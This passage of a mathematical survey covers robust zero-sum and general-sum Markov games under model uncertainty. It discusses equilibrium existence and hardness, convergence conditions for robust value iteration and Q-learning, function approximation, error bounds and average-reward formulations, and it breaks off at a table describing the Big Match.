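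The gap arises because the payoff contains the product of the minimiser's probability and Nature's share. The payoff is linear in each separately but not convex in both together, and a minimax theorem for one player against the pair would require joint convexity. The gap disappears if Nature sees the minimiser's action before choosing θ, or if the two can base their choices on a shared random signal. In either case, they can hold the staying probability to 0.7 even when they commit first. The gap never arises when each triple (s, a, b) has its own set, as in Zhou and Wei's model.

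### Continuous states and discretisation

Many systems have continuous states, such as positions or temperatures. Averages over next states then become integrals, and the distance between two value functions becomes the least upper bound on their absolute difference. The contraction proof stays the same for bounded functions. But T must also produce a function that can be integrated in the next round, and it may not do so when it takes an infimum over infinitely many models. Continuity and compactness conditions usually ensure that it does.

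Computing a solution still requires a finite model, and Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2019), in *Approximation of Discounted Minimax Markov Control Problems and Zero-Sum Markov Games*, construct one for a controller who minimises discounted costs against Nature, with general state and action spaces. They assume that the elements of the model are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the inputs causes at most a proportional change in the output. They also assume that all transition distributions have densities relative to one reference distribution. They can then bound the errors in the value and the computed strategy by how finely they divide the states and actions. They extend the results to two-player zero-sum Markov games.

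A simple grid shows how such errors behave. Suppose that every state lies within distance h of a grid point, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let the approximate operator T_h evaluate Tv only at the nearest grid point. It is still a gamma-contraction, and since TV = V, replacing T by T_h changes V by at most Lh. If V_h is the fixed point of T_h, then

‖V_h − V‖ ≤ ‖T_h V_h − T_h V‖ + ‖T_h V − TV‖ ≤ γ‖V_h − V‖ + Lh

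so the error is at most Lh/(1 − γ).

The constant L depends on how quickly rewards and uncertainty sets change from state to state. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it travels. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of distributions is the furthest that any member of one set lies from the other set. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes rewards by at most K and uncertainty sets by at most M in Hausdorff distance. If v changes by at most L per unit, then Tv changes by at most K + γML, because each distribution in one state's set has a counterpart nearby in the other's. Starting from zero and iterating gives

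L = K/(1 − γM)

provided that γM < 1. Contraction needs only γ < 1, so value iteration may converge in a game where this bound on the grid error does not exist.

With K = M = 1 and γ = 0.9, L is 10, and a grid with h = 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires h = 0.0001, or 5,000 grid points on an interval of length 1. A unit square requires 25 million points if distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences.

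## 2011 to 2025: when each player fears a different model

When the players share one worst case, the model is chosen to minimise the maximiser's payoff, so only the maximiser has to guard against errors in the model. But both players may depend on the same imperfect estimate. If each prepares for the model that is worst for itself, their worst-case payoffs no longer add up to zero. Each player can still compute a guaranteed value by value iteration, but finding an equilibrium pair of policies becomes much harder.

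### One system, two worst cases

In the uncertain running system, the maximiser fears failures and can guarantee 2.17, as in the shared worst case. The minimiser wants the rewards to stop, so it fears a system that rarely fails, with staying probabilities of 1.0 when the actions match and 0.6 when they differ. By choosing A and B equally often, it can limit its expected loss to 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.57. The nominal value, 2.70, lies between these two guarantees.

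Counted as payoffs, 2.17 and −3.57 add up to −1.40. A constant sum would do no harm, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change its choices. But here the sum depends on how the two play:

| Play | Maximiser's worst case | Nominal value | Minimiser's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions always match | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10.00 |
| Both mix equally | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.57 |
| Actions never match | 1.56 | 1.82 | 2.17 |

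Zhou and Wei point out that the maximiser judges a pair of policies by its lowest payoff over the uncertainty set, and the minimiser by its highest. These two values are equal only when the uncertainty does not affect the pair's payoff. Going from never matching to always matching raises the maximiser's worst-case payoff by 2.01 and the minimiser's by 7.83, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

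### Equilibrium without a common payoff

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, studied games in which every player applies its own worst case. Their solution is a robust Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating when each player judges by its own worst case. They proved that one exists for any finite number of players under these conditions:

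- The game has finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor below one.
- The uncertain rewards and transition probabilities lie in closed and bounded sets, which all players know.
- Nature may choose new values from a state's set on every visit to that state.
- All players use stationary policies and know that the others also prepare for the worst.

The first half of the proof holds the other players' policies fixed. The remaining player faces a single-agent robust decision process, whose Bellman operator is a contraction, so its best worst-case value is unique. The second half applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the map from each set of policies to the best replies against it. The theorem requires any mixture of two best replies to be a best reply too, which holds because a player's worst-case payoff is a minimum of linear functions of its own mixed action, so mixing two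 best replies cannot lower it. The uncertainty sets need not be convex.

Kardeş and colleagues left open whether players lose anything by using only stationary policies. Grand-Clément's theorem for one agent partly answers this question. If the sets are convex and the opponents' policies are stationary, a player cannot gain by using the history of play.

Their application is a server that processes data packets. A service provider chooses how fast to serve them, a router chooses how fast to admit them, and every cost or reward is a payment from one to the other. The server may be faster or slower than intended. The provider earns more from a long queue, so it fears fast service, while the router pays for waiting packets and fears slow service. With up to 30 packets and γ = 0.95, the equilibrium values for an initially empty system are:

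| Width of the range of service times | Provider's worst-case profit | Router's worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,185.3 | 1,192.2 |
| 10 seconds | 1,175.4 | 1,210.5 |
| 18 seconds | 1,168.8 | 1,232.9 |

Kardeş and colleagues then simulated the game with service rates drawn at random from these ranges. The robust policies gave almost the same average payment as policies computed for the nominal model, but its standard deviation was 2 to 14 per cent lower. With the widest range, the provider did better than its worst case in 99 per cent of runs and the router in 96 per cent. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, so they rarely approach a worst case in which every error hurts the same player.

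### How uncertainty gives opponents a common interest

All equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game have the same value. Kardeş and colleagues note that this may fail once each player applies its own worst case. A game with a single step shows why. The minimiser pays the maximiser an uncertain amount in one of these ranges, where a negative amount means that the maximiser pays:

| | Left | Right |
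|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 to 2 | −3 to 3 |
| Bottom | −3 to 3 | −2 to 1 |

If both players go by the midpoints, Top is always better for the maximiser and Right is always better for the minimiser, so the value is 0. With separate worst cases, the maximiser counts on the lower end of each range and the minimiser on the upper end. Both now want to avoid the cells where the range runs from −3 to 3, and the game has three equilibria:

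| Equilibrium | Maximiser receives at least | Minimiser pays at most |
|---|---|---|
| Top and Left | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom and Right | −2 | 1 |
| Top with probability 2/3, Left with probability 1/3 | −2.33 | 2.33 |

By their own estimates, both players do better in either pure equilibrium than in the mixed one. They have opposing interests in the size of the payment, but both have an interest in making it predictable.

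### A guarantee is easier to compute than an equilibrium

A player who only wants a guarantee does not need to know what the opponent fears. The maximiser's guaranteed value is the fixed point of the operator T for the shared worst case. The minimiser's comes from the same operator with the highest average in place of the lowest:

(T⁺v)(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ sup Σ P(s′) v(s′) ]

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over the distributions in U(s, a, b). The highest average is monotone and rises by c when v rises by c, so T⁺ is also a gamma-contraction. Each player can run its own value iteration. In the running system these converge to 2.17 and 3.57.

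In every robust Nash equilibrium, each player does at least as well as the best value it can guarantee, because otherwise it could switch to the policy that guarantees that value. But two policies that give the best guarantees need not form an equilibrium. In the payment game, for example, the maximiser guarantees itself at least −2.33 by playing Top with probability 1/3, and the minimiser guarantees that it pays no more than 2.33 by playing Left with probability 2/3. Against that minimiser, the maximiser could raise its worst case to −1.67 by always playing Top.

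To look for an equilibrium by value iteration, one would keep a value function for each player. In each round, one would build a game with two payoff tables for every state, find an equilibrium, and use its two payoffs as the new values. Blackwell's second condition still holds if a fixed rule selects among multiple equilibria, because adding c to one player's values in every state adds γc to all that player's payoffs and leaves the equilibria unchanged.

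It is monotonicity that fails. Suppose that the worst-case payoffs in some state, the maximiser's first and then the minimiser's, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Bottom | −1.1, −1 | −3.1, 0 |

The maximiser prefers Top whatever the minimiser does, the minimiser answers with Left, and the maximiser gets −1. If the maximiser's values in the states that follow Bottom rise so that its bottom-row payoffs increase by 0.2, it prefers Bottom, the minimiser answers with Right, and the maximiser gets −2.9. The higher continuation values lower its payoff by 1.9.

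In a zero-sum matrix game, raising the entries never lowers the value. Here, however, the minimiser switches actions because its own payoffs favour the switch, and the maximiser's value drops by far more than the change in the entries that caused it. If the two rows are closer together, an even smaller change in the entries has nearly the same effect, so no positive discount factor makes this update a contraction in general.

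Taking turns at best replies doesn't solve the problem either, because the sequence of replies may cycle even though each reply is the solution of a contraction problem. In the running system, the maximiser would always reply by matching and the minimiser by switching, so they would keep changing their policies forever.

### Learning an equilibrium

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, applied the same equilibrium concept to agents that learn in simulators. Their original motivation was autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often do badly in practice. They used the 2011 theorem to establish that an equilibrium exists and developed algorithms for the case where only the rewards are uncertain.

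One of these is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. After each step, the algorithm computes an equilibrium from all players' estimates in the new state. It then moves the estimate for the last state and actions towards the reward plus the discounted equilibrium payoff. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges in two-player games under three assumptions:

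1. Play visits every state and action infinitely often.
2. The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
3. Every one-step game that comes up during learning has an equilibrium of a special kind. Either it gives each player the highest payoff possible in that game, or neither player's payoff falls when the other one deviates.

The last assumption supplies the missing contraction. Equilibria of ordinary zero-sum games always satisfy it, since a player who deviates from equilibrium can only help the other, but none of the three equilibria in the payment game does. As written, the option of a highest possible payoff compares the worst case at the equilibrium with the payoffs under every reward function in the set, so it can hold only if uncertainty has no effect on what the players earn there. Zhang and colleagues call the assumptions "a bit restrictive" and present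 the theorem as a proof of concept.

For larger problems they trained neural networks. Their method, Robust-MADDPG, extends a standard algorithm called MADDPG by giving each agent an opposing network that plays Nature and chooses its rewards. They compared it with MADDPG and with M3DDPG, which guards against changes in the opponents' policies but not against errors in the model. The tests added random noise to the rewards in four simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent tries to occupy a target while an adversary tries to push it away. Against an adversary trained with MADDPG, the agent occupied the target for this many steps per episode on average:

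| Agent's training method | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 | Noise level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Robust-MADDPG | 5.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

Robust training reduced the agent's score by more than two thirds without noise but almost quadrupled it at the highest noise level. In a pursuit game, by contrast, robust predators caught their prey more often than standard ones even without noise. Both tests used random noise centred on the true reward, not the worst reward function in a set. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much an agent could gain by deviating, so the scores do not show whether the policies were close to a robust Nash equilibrium.

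### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

According to *Roping in Uncertainty*, finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a zero-sum game with one state, one step and a separate range for each reward. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each amounts to finding an end of a path in an enormous graph where every point has at most one predecessor and one successor. The problem supplies the start of a path, so an end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would yield one for every problem in the class, and no such algorithm is known. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is a standard example of a PPAD-hard problem.

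The proof turns any such game into a robust zero-sum game. Let A(a, b) and B(a, b) be the two players' payoffs.

1. Subtract a constant from all payoffs so that none is positive. This does not change the equilibria.
2. Let the minimiser pay the maximiser an uncertain amount between A(a, b) and −B(a, b). The nominal payment is the midpoint, so the nominal game is zero-sum.
3. The maximiser counts on receiving only A(a, b). The minimiser expects to pay −B(a, b), which is a payoff of B(a, b).

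The robust equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The payment game above comes from a coordination game in this way. The original game gives the players 2 and 1 at Top and Left, 1 and 2 at Bottom and Right, and 0 each in the other cells. Subtracting 3 from every payoff gives the ranges in the table.

When only the transition probabilities are uncertain, *Roping in Uncertainty* shows that two steps and two states are enough for PPAD-hardness. The printed proof mistakenly makes the second reward depend on the second-step actions, while the argument needs it to depend on the first-step actions. A small change fixes this. The second reward can be M in one state and −M in the other, whatever the players do there, and the probability of reaching the better state can range from 1/2 − d to 1/2 + d for each pair of first-step actions. The expected second reward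 then ranges from −2dM to 2dM. If M is large enough, choosing the first reward and d separately for each pair reproduces any ranges of total reward. With M = 3, for example, Top and Left needs a first reward of 0.5 and a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, which gives expected totals from −1 to 2.

The difficulty remains with discounting. The same construction works in a discounted game that never ends if the second payments are M/γ and −M/γ and play then moves to an absorbing state with no rewards. Value iteration still finds each player's guaranteed value in this game.

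### Uncertainty sets that keep the game zero-sum

In a one-step game, uncertainty lowers the expected payoff of each player by some penalty. If every reward has its own range, the penalty averages the half-widths of the ranges over the cells, so it depends on the product of the two players' probabilities. *Roping in Uncertainty* identifies this product as the source of the difficulty, and looks for sets where each player's penalty splits into a part that depends only on its own mixed action and a part that depends only on the opponent's. A player cannot influence the opponent's part, so it can ignore it when choosing an action. The equilibria are then those of a zero-sum game with the common payoff

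r(π, ν) − Ω₁(π) + Ω₂(ν)

Here r(π, ν) is the expected nominal reward when the maximiser uses the mixed action π and the minimiser uses ν. Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the players' penalties for their own mixed actions. A game with such penalties is called regularised. An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time if the penalties are easy to compute and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount.

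In the simplest case, all ranges are equally wide, so the penalty is constant and the equilibria are those of the nominal game. Suppose instead that, for each of the minimiser's actions, the errors in the maximiser's rewards form a vector of length at most α. The maximiser's penalty is then α times the length of its vector of action probabilities. With two actions, it loses α if it always plays the same one and 0.71α if it mixes equally, so this kind of uncertainty gives a player a reason to mix more evenly. The corresponding theorem in the paper bounds a different matrix norm, for which the penalty would still depend on the opponent's mixed action. Other uncertainty sets in the paper lead to well-known regularisers such as entropy, but their ranges depend on how often the player uses each action, which errors in a simulator normally do not.

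The paper extends the result to games with many steps by working backwards from the last one, but this needs a further condition. The part of the penalty that a player can ignore within a state still affects what that state is worth, so it also affects the choices that lead there. Suppose each cell of the payment game leads to its own state, where the players have no choices left and the minimiser pays an amount in that cell's range. The penalty in each of these states is a constant, so it splits as required. Yet the first step is the payment game again, with its three equilibria, and the same construction can represent any two-player game. Working backwards succeeds if, at each step, the two players' penalties have the same total in every state, for example when all the ranges are equally wide.

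### Choosing between the two models

The shared worst case suits a defender who faces both an attacker and random faults. The defender needs a bound that holds whatever the attacker does and whichever faults occur, so the attacker's beliefs about the faults don't matter. The bound may be pessimistic, because it assumes the faults favour the attacker at every step, but the defender can compute it by value iteration.

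Giving each player a separate worst case makes sense when both distrust the same simulator, as the service provider and the router do. The aim is then to predict how cautious opponents will behave, and a model in which uncertainty always helps one player gets that player's behavior wrong. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) gives the example of a fisherman and a law-enforcement agency that tries to prevent illegal fishing. If they play an equilibrium learned in a simulator and the real environment differs slightly, the payoff of one or both may collapse.

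However, players need to know more to play a robust equilibrium than to secure a guarantee. Each has to know which model the other fears, although Kardeş and colleagues note that an equilibrium still exists if some players ignore uncertainty. When there are several equilibria, the players also have to expect the same one. In the payment game, a maximiser who plays Top because it expects Left counts on at least −1, but may get −3 if the minimiser plays Right. Playing Top only a third of the time guarantees it an expected payment of at least −2.33 against either action.

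## 2011 to 2023: cases that need more than a discount factor below one

Value iteration for a robust game converges for every discount factor γ below one if rewards are bounded, Nature chooses valid probability distributions, and the algorithm stores each new value function exactly. When one of these conditions fails, convergence may require a smaller γ or a smaller uncertainty set. Some published restrictions rule out cases where the iteration could diverge, while others arise only from simplifications in an algorithm or proof.

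### Weights that are not probabilities

Suppose Nature's weights w for the next states may be negative or may not add up to one. The robust operator T still takes the lowest weighted sum of v for each pair of actions and solves the resulting matrix game.

Let K be the largest sum of absolute entries, Σ |w(s′)|, among the vectors that Nature may choose. If u and v differ by at most d in every state, then for each w

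|Σ w(s′) u(s′) − Σ w(s′) v(s′)| ≤ Σ |w(s′)| d ≤ Kd

Neither the infimum over w nor the matrix game can enlarge this difference, so

‖Tu − Tv‖ ≤ γK ‖u − v‖

and T is certain to be a contraction if γ < 1/K. Probability distributions have K = 1, which gives back the usual result. If the weights add up to one but the negative ones add up to −m, the sum of absolute entries is 1 + 2m.

In the running system, this can go wrong when the minimiser computes its own guarantee, for which Nature raises the staying probabilities. Suppose that the radius is 0.5 and the modeller forgets to cap probabilities at one. The staying coefficients become 1.4 when the actions match and 1.0 when they differ, and the matrix game has value 1.2. Each round computes

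new v(running) = 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × v(running) = 1 + 1.08 v(running)

and the iterates from zero, 1, 2.08, 3.25 and 4.51, grow without limit. With the cap, both coefficients are 1.0 and the iterates converge to 10.

Without the cap, the iteration converges only if γ is below 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833. The general rule guarantees convergence only below 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714, because it uses the largest coefficient and does not account for the players' mixed strategies. The failed state's weight does not matter here because its value stays at 0. Even when the iteration converges, the limit can be wrong. At γ = 0.8 it is 25, although a system that earns 1 per step cannot be worth more than 5.

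If Nature may lower the coefficients by 0.8 and the modeller forgets that they cannot fall below zero, they become 0.1 and −0.3, and the matrix game has value −0.1 times v(running). For a positive estimate x, each round turns x into 1 − 0.09x. This multiplies distances by 0.09, but it is not monotone, because a larger x gives a smaller result. The iterates from zero are 1, 0.91, 0.918 and 0.917. They alternate above and below the limit, so they no longer provide lower bounds. The limit, 0.917, is impossible, since the maximiser earns 1 on the first step alone. When the coefficients are kept from falling below zero, the value is 1.05.

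### Learning without knowing the nominal model

*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) leaves out the caps because its robust version of Q-learning cannot compute them. The algorithm processes a simulator's transitions one at a time, without estimating the nominal probabilities, and is given only a bound on how far the true probabilities may deviate from them. Whether a deviation would make some probability negative depends on the unknown nominal model, so the algorithm ignores this limit and uses a larger proxy set.

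Let β be the largest distance from a vector in the proxy set to the nearest vector in the true set, where distance means the sum of absolute differences. Roy and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes the algorithm converges if

γ(1 + β) < 1

and that the relative error of the resulting values is at most γβ/(1 − γ(1 + β)). The condition agrees with the general rule, because a vector within β of a probability distribution has absolute entries that add up to at most 1 + β. (One step of the published proof treats the proxy weights as non-negative, but the bound on absolute entries gives the same factor.)

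At γ = 0.9, β must be below 0.111, and the guarantee becomes weak well before that:

| β | Largest relative error at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 82% |
| 0.10 | 900% |

Value iteration can converge even when the condition fails. In the running system with radius 0.2, the proxy set allows a staying coefficient of 1.1 and a failure coefficient of −0.1, so β is 0.2 and the theorem covers only γ below 0.833. At γ = 0.9, the minimiser's value iteration with this set still converges, with factor 0.81, but to 5.26 instead of the correct value of 4.26.

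The proxy set is exact only if every nominal probability is far enough from zero and one. In a large system, most states cannot be reached in one step from a given state, so their nominal probabilities are zero, and a ball around such a distribution always contains negative weights. Roy and colleagues tested their algorithms on standard control tasks and small text-based games. They report that performance got worse once the proxy set extended beyond the true probabilities, and they attribute this to β.

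Wang and Zou attribute the restriction on γ to the proxy set and avoid both by using contamination sets. The worst case over a contamination set depends on the nominal model only through the nominal average. A single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average, so the algorithm needs neither the nominal probabilities nor a proxy. Every vector in the set is a probability distribution, and their robust Q-learning converges for every γ below one, so learning from samples does not require the stricter condition.

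### Replacing Nature's choice by a penalty

Speed is another reason to ignore the limits on probabilities. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, study one agent whose transition probabilities may deviate from the nominal ones by a vector of Euclidean length at most α. If the set contains the whole ball, the worst case has a closed formula. For a policy π, the worst one-step value is the nominal one minus

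αγ ‖π‖₂ ‖v‖₂

where ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared values over states, and ‖π‖₂ is the same for the action probabilities. This replaces an optimisation problem in every state by a penalty, or regulariser, that takes little time to compute. On a 5-by-5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a solver.

The ball contains vectors that are not probability distributions, so Derman and colleagues need to limit its radius. For a problem with n states, they require

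α ≤ (1 − γ − ε)/(γ√n)

for some ε > 0, and show that the operator then shrinks distances by at least the factor 1 − ε. The general rule again gives exactly this condition. The absolute entries of a vector of length α add up to at most α√n, so K is at most 1 + α√n, and γK ≤ 1 − ε rearranges to the inequality above. With 25 states, α must be below 0.022 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.002 at γ = 0.99. If the radius instead limits the sum of absolute deviations, n drops out and the limit is (1 − γ)/γ, the same as the limit on β for proxy sets.

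Monotonicity requires a second condition. The radius α must not exceed the smallest value of

Σ x(a) P₀(s′ | s, a) y(s′)

over all non-negative vectors x and y of Euclidean length one, where the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. Derman and colleagues write that the interpretation of this bound "remains unclear", but it is simply the smallest nominal transition probability from s. Putting all of x on one action and all of y on one next state gives a single probability, and no other choice gives less than the smallest one, because the entries of a non-negative vector of length one add up to at least one. The condition therefore keeps Nature's weights from becoming negative. It is severe, since α has to be zero whenever some next state is impossible. In an ordinary grid world, where each step leads to a neighbouring cell, it permits no uncertainty about transitions at all.

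The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), keeps both conditions. The first, a limit on uncertainty, is needed because the ball contains vectors that do not add up to one. The paper instead explains it by saying that a larger γ means a longer horizon and more randomness, which call for less uncertainty. But the ordinary robust operator has the same horizon and needs no such limit, as Derman and colleagues note when they introduce it.

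A modified penalty removes the restriction on γ. If the deviations must add up to zero, the penalty depends on how far v is from its average over states instead of on the size of v. Adding a constant to v then leaves the penalty unchanged, so T(v + c) = Tv + γc. If α is at most the smallest nominal probability, the operator is also monotone and a γ-contraction for every γ below one. If some nominal probabilities are zero, an exact answer still requires capping the weights, which brings back the optimisation problem that the penalty was meant to avoid.

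### Projecting onto features

A large game may have too many states to store a value for each one. A common alternative is to describe each state by a few numbers, called features, and approximate its value by a weighted sum of them. After each application of the Bellman operator, the algorithm projects the result onto the nearest function of this form. Distance is usually measured by a sum of squared differences, with each state weighted by how often the process that supplies the training data visits it.

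The projection never increases this weighted distance, but it can increase the largest difference over states, which is the distance that T shrinks. Suppose there are two states, no rewards, and a single feature equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Every approximation has the form (x, 2x), which includes the true value, zero. The sampling process moves to each state with probability 1/2, while Nature may choose any distribution.

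With γ = 0.9 and initial estimates of −1 and −2, T gives −1.8 in both states because nature always picks the second state. The nearest function of the required form is (−1.08, −2.16). T reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8, but the projection raises it to 2.16. Each further round multiplies the error by 1.08, so the estimates diverge, whereas value iteration without the projection converges to zero.

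Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, found a condition that rules this out when one agent evaluates a fixed policy. There must be a constant b below one such that

γP(s′ | s) ≤ b P̂(s′ | s)

for every permitted model P and all states s and s′, where P̂ is the sampling process. The proof has three steps:

1. At each state, the outputs for u and v differ by at most b times the average of |u − v| under the sampling process.
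2. Averaging under that process does not increase the weighted distance, because the weights are its own long-run visiting frequencies.
3. The projection does not increase the distance either, so each round shrinks it by at least the factor b.

The iteration therefore converges, and the error of its limit is at most 1/(1 − b) times that of the best available approximation.

This condition allows little uncertainty. Every permitted probability must be less than 1/γ times its counterpart in the sampling process, so it can be at most 11 per cent higher at γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent higher at γ = 0.99. In the two-state example, the condition requires Nature to give the second state a probability below 0.556, but the projected iteration converges as long as this probability stays below 0.852. Some limit is therefore necessary, but it need not be this strict.

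Tamar and colleagues also describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary for convergence. They tested their method on trading options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, with γ = 0.98 and an uncertainty set that severely violated the condition. They had no convergence problems in any experiment. The robust policies were less likely than policies for the nominal model to end with a low payoff, but also less likely to earn a high one. However, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) report in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* that the iteration may diverge if the condition fails at even one state whose value is not approximated. The condition does not apply to transitions into terminal states, where the value is known to be zero.

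The same argument covers a game only under a stronger requirement. Because the players' actions change when v changes, one sampling process must satisfy the inequality for every pair of actions. Take the largest probability that any permitted model and action pair assigns to each next state. If there are no terminal states, these probabilities must add up to less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 1.11, so the players and Nature together can have little influence on which state comes next.

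Grid cells and nearest-neighbour methods avoid this problem because they estimate each value as an average of other values. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions, so the combined operator is a γ-contraction for every γ below one. The grid for continuous states in the earlier section works this way. In the two-state example, one cell covering both states would multiply the error by 0.9 each round.

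Another approach is to minimise the error in the projected equation by gradient steps. Wang and Zou's gradient method converges without an extra condition on γ, but only to a stationary point, where small changes to the feature weights no longer reduce the error to first order. The value estimate at that point need not be close to the robust value.

When combining features with a proxy set, Roy and colleagues also require b² + γ²β² < 1/2, with β now measured in a weighted distance. If β is exactly zero, b below 1 is enough, but for any positive β, b must be below about 0.71. This jump is an artefact of the proof, which bounds (x + y)² by 2(x² + y²). Applying the triangle inequality to the weighted distance instead gives the condition b + γβ < 1, which has no jump and is always weaker.

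### Rewards without an upper limit

In some models, such as those of economic growth, rewards can grow without limit. The distance between two value functions may then be infinite, and the Bellman equation can have solutions other than the true value function. For example, in a chain of states 0, 1, 2, … where each step leads from n to n + 1 with zero reward, every state has value zero. But at γ = 0.9 the function v(n) = (1/0.9)ⁿ also satisfies the Bellman equation v(n) = 0.9 v(n + 1), as does any multiple of it.

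A weighted norm excludes such solutions. Choose a positive function ω(s) that grows at least as fast as the rewards, and measure the distance between u and v by the largest value of |u(s) − v(s)|/ω(s). Suppose that for some number g, every permitted model satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) ω(s′) ≤ g ω(s)

If u and v are at distance d, their averages over the next state differ by at most gdω(s), so T is a contraction with factor γg, provided γg < 1. In the chain, ω(n) = 1.1ⁿ gives a factor of 0.99. The false solutions grow by 11 per cent per state, faster than ω, so their norm is infinite and the theorem excludes them.

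When rewards are unbounded, the size of the uncertainty set affects which discount factors are safe, unlike in the bounded case. Suppose the reward rises by 20 per cent with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays the same, and γ is 0.9. With ω equal to the reward, g is 1.1 and γg is 0.99. If Nature may raise the probability to 0.6, g becomes 1.12 and γg becomes 1.008, which is above one.

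For a minimiser who pays these rewards, the failure is real, because the expected discounted payments grow by 0.8 per cent per step and their sum is infinite. For the maximiser, the worst case is the lowest probability Nature can choose. If that is 0.4, the expected discounted rewards are multiplied by 0.972 at each step, and the maximiser is still guaranteed an expected total of about 36 times the current reward. The condition is therefore stricter than the maximiser's guarantee requires.

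Capping the rewards at any finite level restores ordinary contraction for every γ below one. But when γg exceeds one, as it does for this minimiser, the answer depends heavily on where the cap is.

### How approximation errors grow

Even when T is a γ-contraction, errors accumulate more as γ approaches one. Suppose each round of value iteration in a zero-sum game has an error of at most δ in every state, for example because the algorithm can only store an approximation. As with inexact matrix games, the estimates settle within δ/(1 − γ) of the true value V.

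The policy based on such an estimate can lose much more. Let v be an estimate with an error of at most e, and let the maximiser use a policy π that is greedy for v. Write T_π for the operator in which π stays fixed while the minimiser and Nature respond as well as they can. Its fixed point V_π is what π guarantees. Because π is greedy, T_π v = Tv, and therefore

‖V − V_π‖ ≤ ‖TV − Tv‖ + ‖T_π v − T_π V_π‖ ≤ γe + γ(e + ‖V − V_π‖)

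so the loss is at most 2γe/(1 − γ). Setting e to δ/(1 − γ) gives 2γδ/(1 − γ)².

| Discount factor | Error in the values, at most | Loss in the policy's guarantee, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10δ | 180δ |
| 0.99 | 100δ | 19,800δ |
| 0.999 | 1,000δ | 1,998,000δ |

Tamar and colleagues obtain the same expression for robust policy iteration with one agent, where δ is the error in evaluating each policy. Their proof relies on monotonicity and contraction, so it also extends to Hoffman and Karp's algorithm, which evaluates the maximiser's policy against a best reply.

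The factor 2γ/(1 − γ) between value error and policy loss cannot be improved in general. Suppose the maximiser can either move, with reward 0, to an absorbing state that gives no further reward, or stay where it is with reward −1.8. Both states have true value 0. If γ = 0.9 and the estimates are −1 for the absorbing state and 1 for the current state, moving appears to be worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying appears to be worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. A greedy policy may therefore stay at every step and lose 18 in total, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the value error of 1.

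Robustness can reduce this kind of loss. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian (2014) merge several states into one and use a robust model to guard against the resulting approximation errors. This improves the bound on the policy's loss by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

All these bounds depend on the largest error in any state, whereas learning algorithms usually minimise an average error, which may be small even if a few states have very wrong values. In 2014, Tamar and colleagues left robust bounds based on average squared error to future work. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses an average error, but for one agent. It assumes a low "robust BE dimension" instead of a limit on individual transition probabilities. This dimension is a measure of complexity defined through the Bellman residuals of the functions that the algorithm can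 represent.

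## 2023 to 2026: robust games with a discount factor near one or none

The bounds on errors and on rounds of value iteration all grow without limit as γ approaches one. Yet some systems, such as warehouse robots and communication networks, run for so long that no discount factor is natural (Roch and Wang, 2026, *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*). Without discounting, convergence has to come from the game having a last step, from its structure, or from the uncertainty.

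### What is lost at γ = 1

At γ = 1, T is no longer a contraction. It has either many fixed points, as in the undiscounted running system, or none, as in a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

The average reward per step stays finite in such games. Instead of a fixed point, one looks for a number g and a function h such that, at γ = 1,

g + h(s) = (Th)(s)

in every state. The number g is the long-run average, and h shows how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. Only the differences in h matter. If the maximiser plays optimally in the matrix games built from h, the sum used for Shapley's games shows that its expected reward over n steps is at least

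ng + h(s₀) − expected value of h(sₙ)

Dividing by n removes the h terms in the limit, so the maximiser guarantees an average of g with a stationary policy. The same argument for the minimiser and Nature shows that the maximiser cannot guarantee more.

Some games have no such pair g and h, even when the players know the transition probabilities. The best-known example is the Big Match:

| | Left | Right |
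|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 now and at every later step | 0 now and at every later step |
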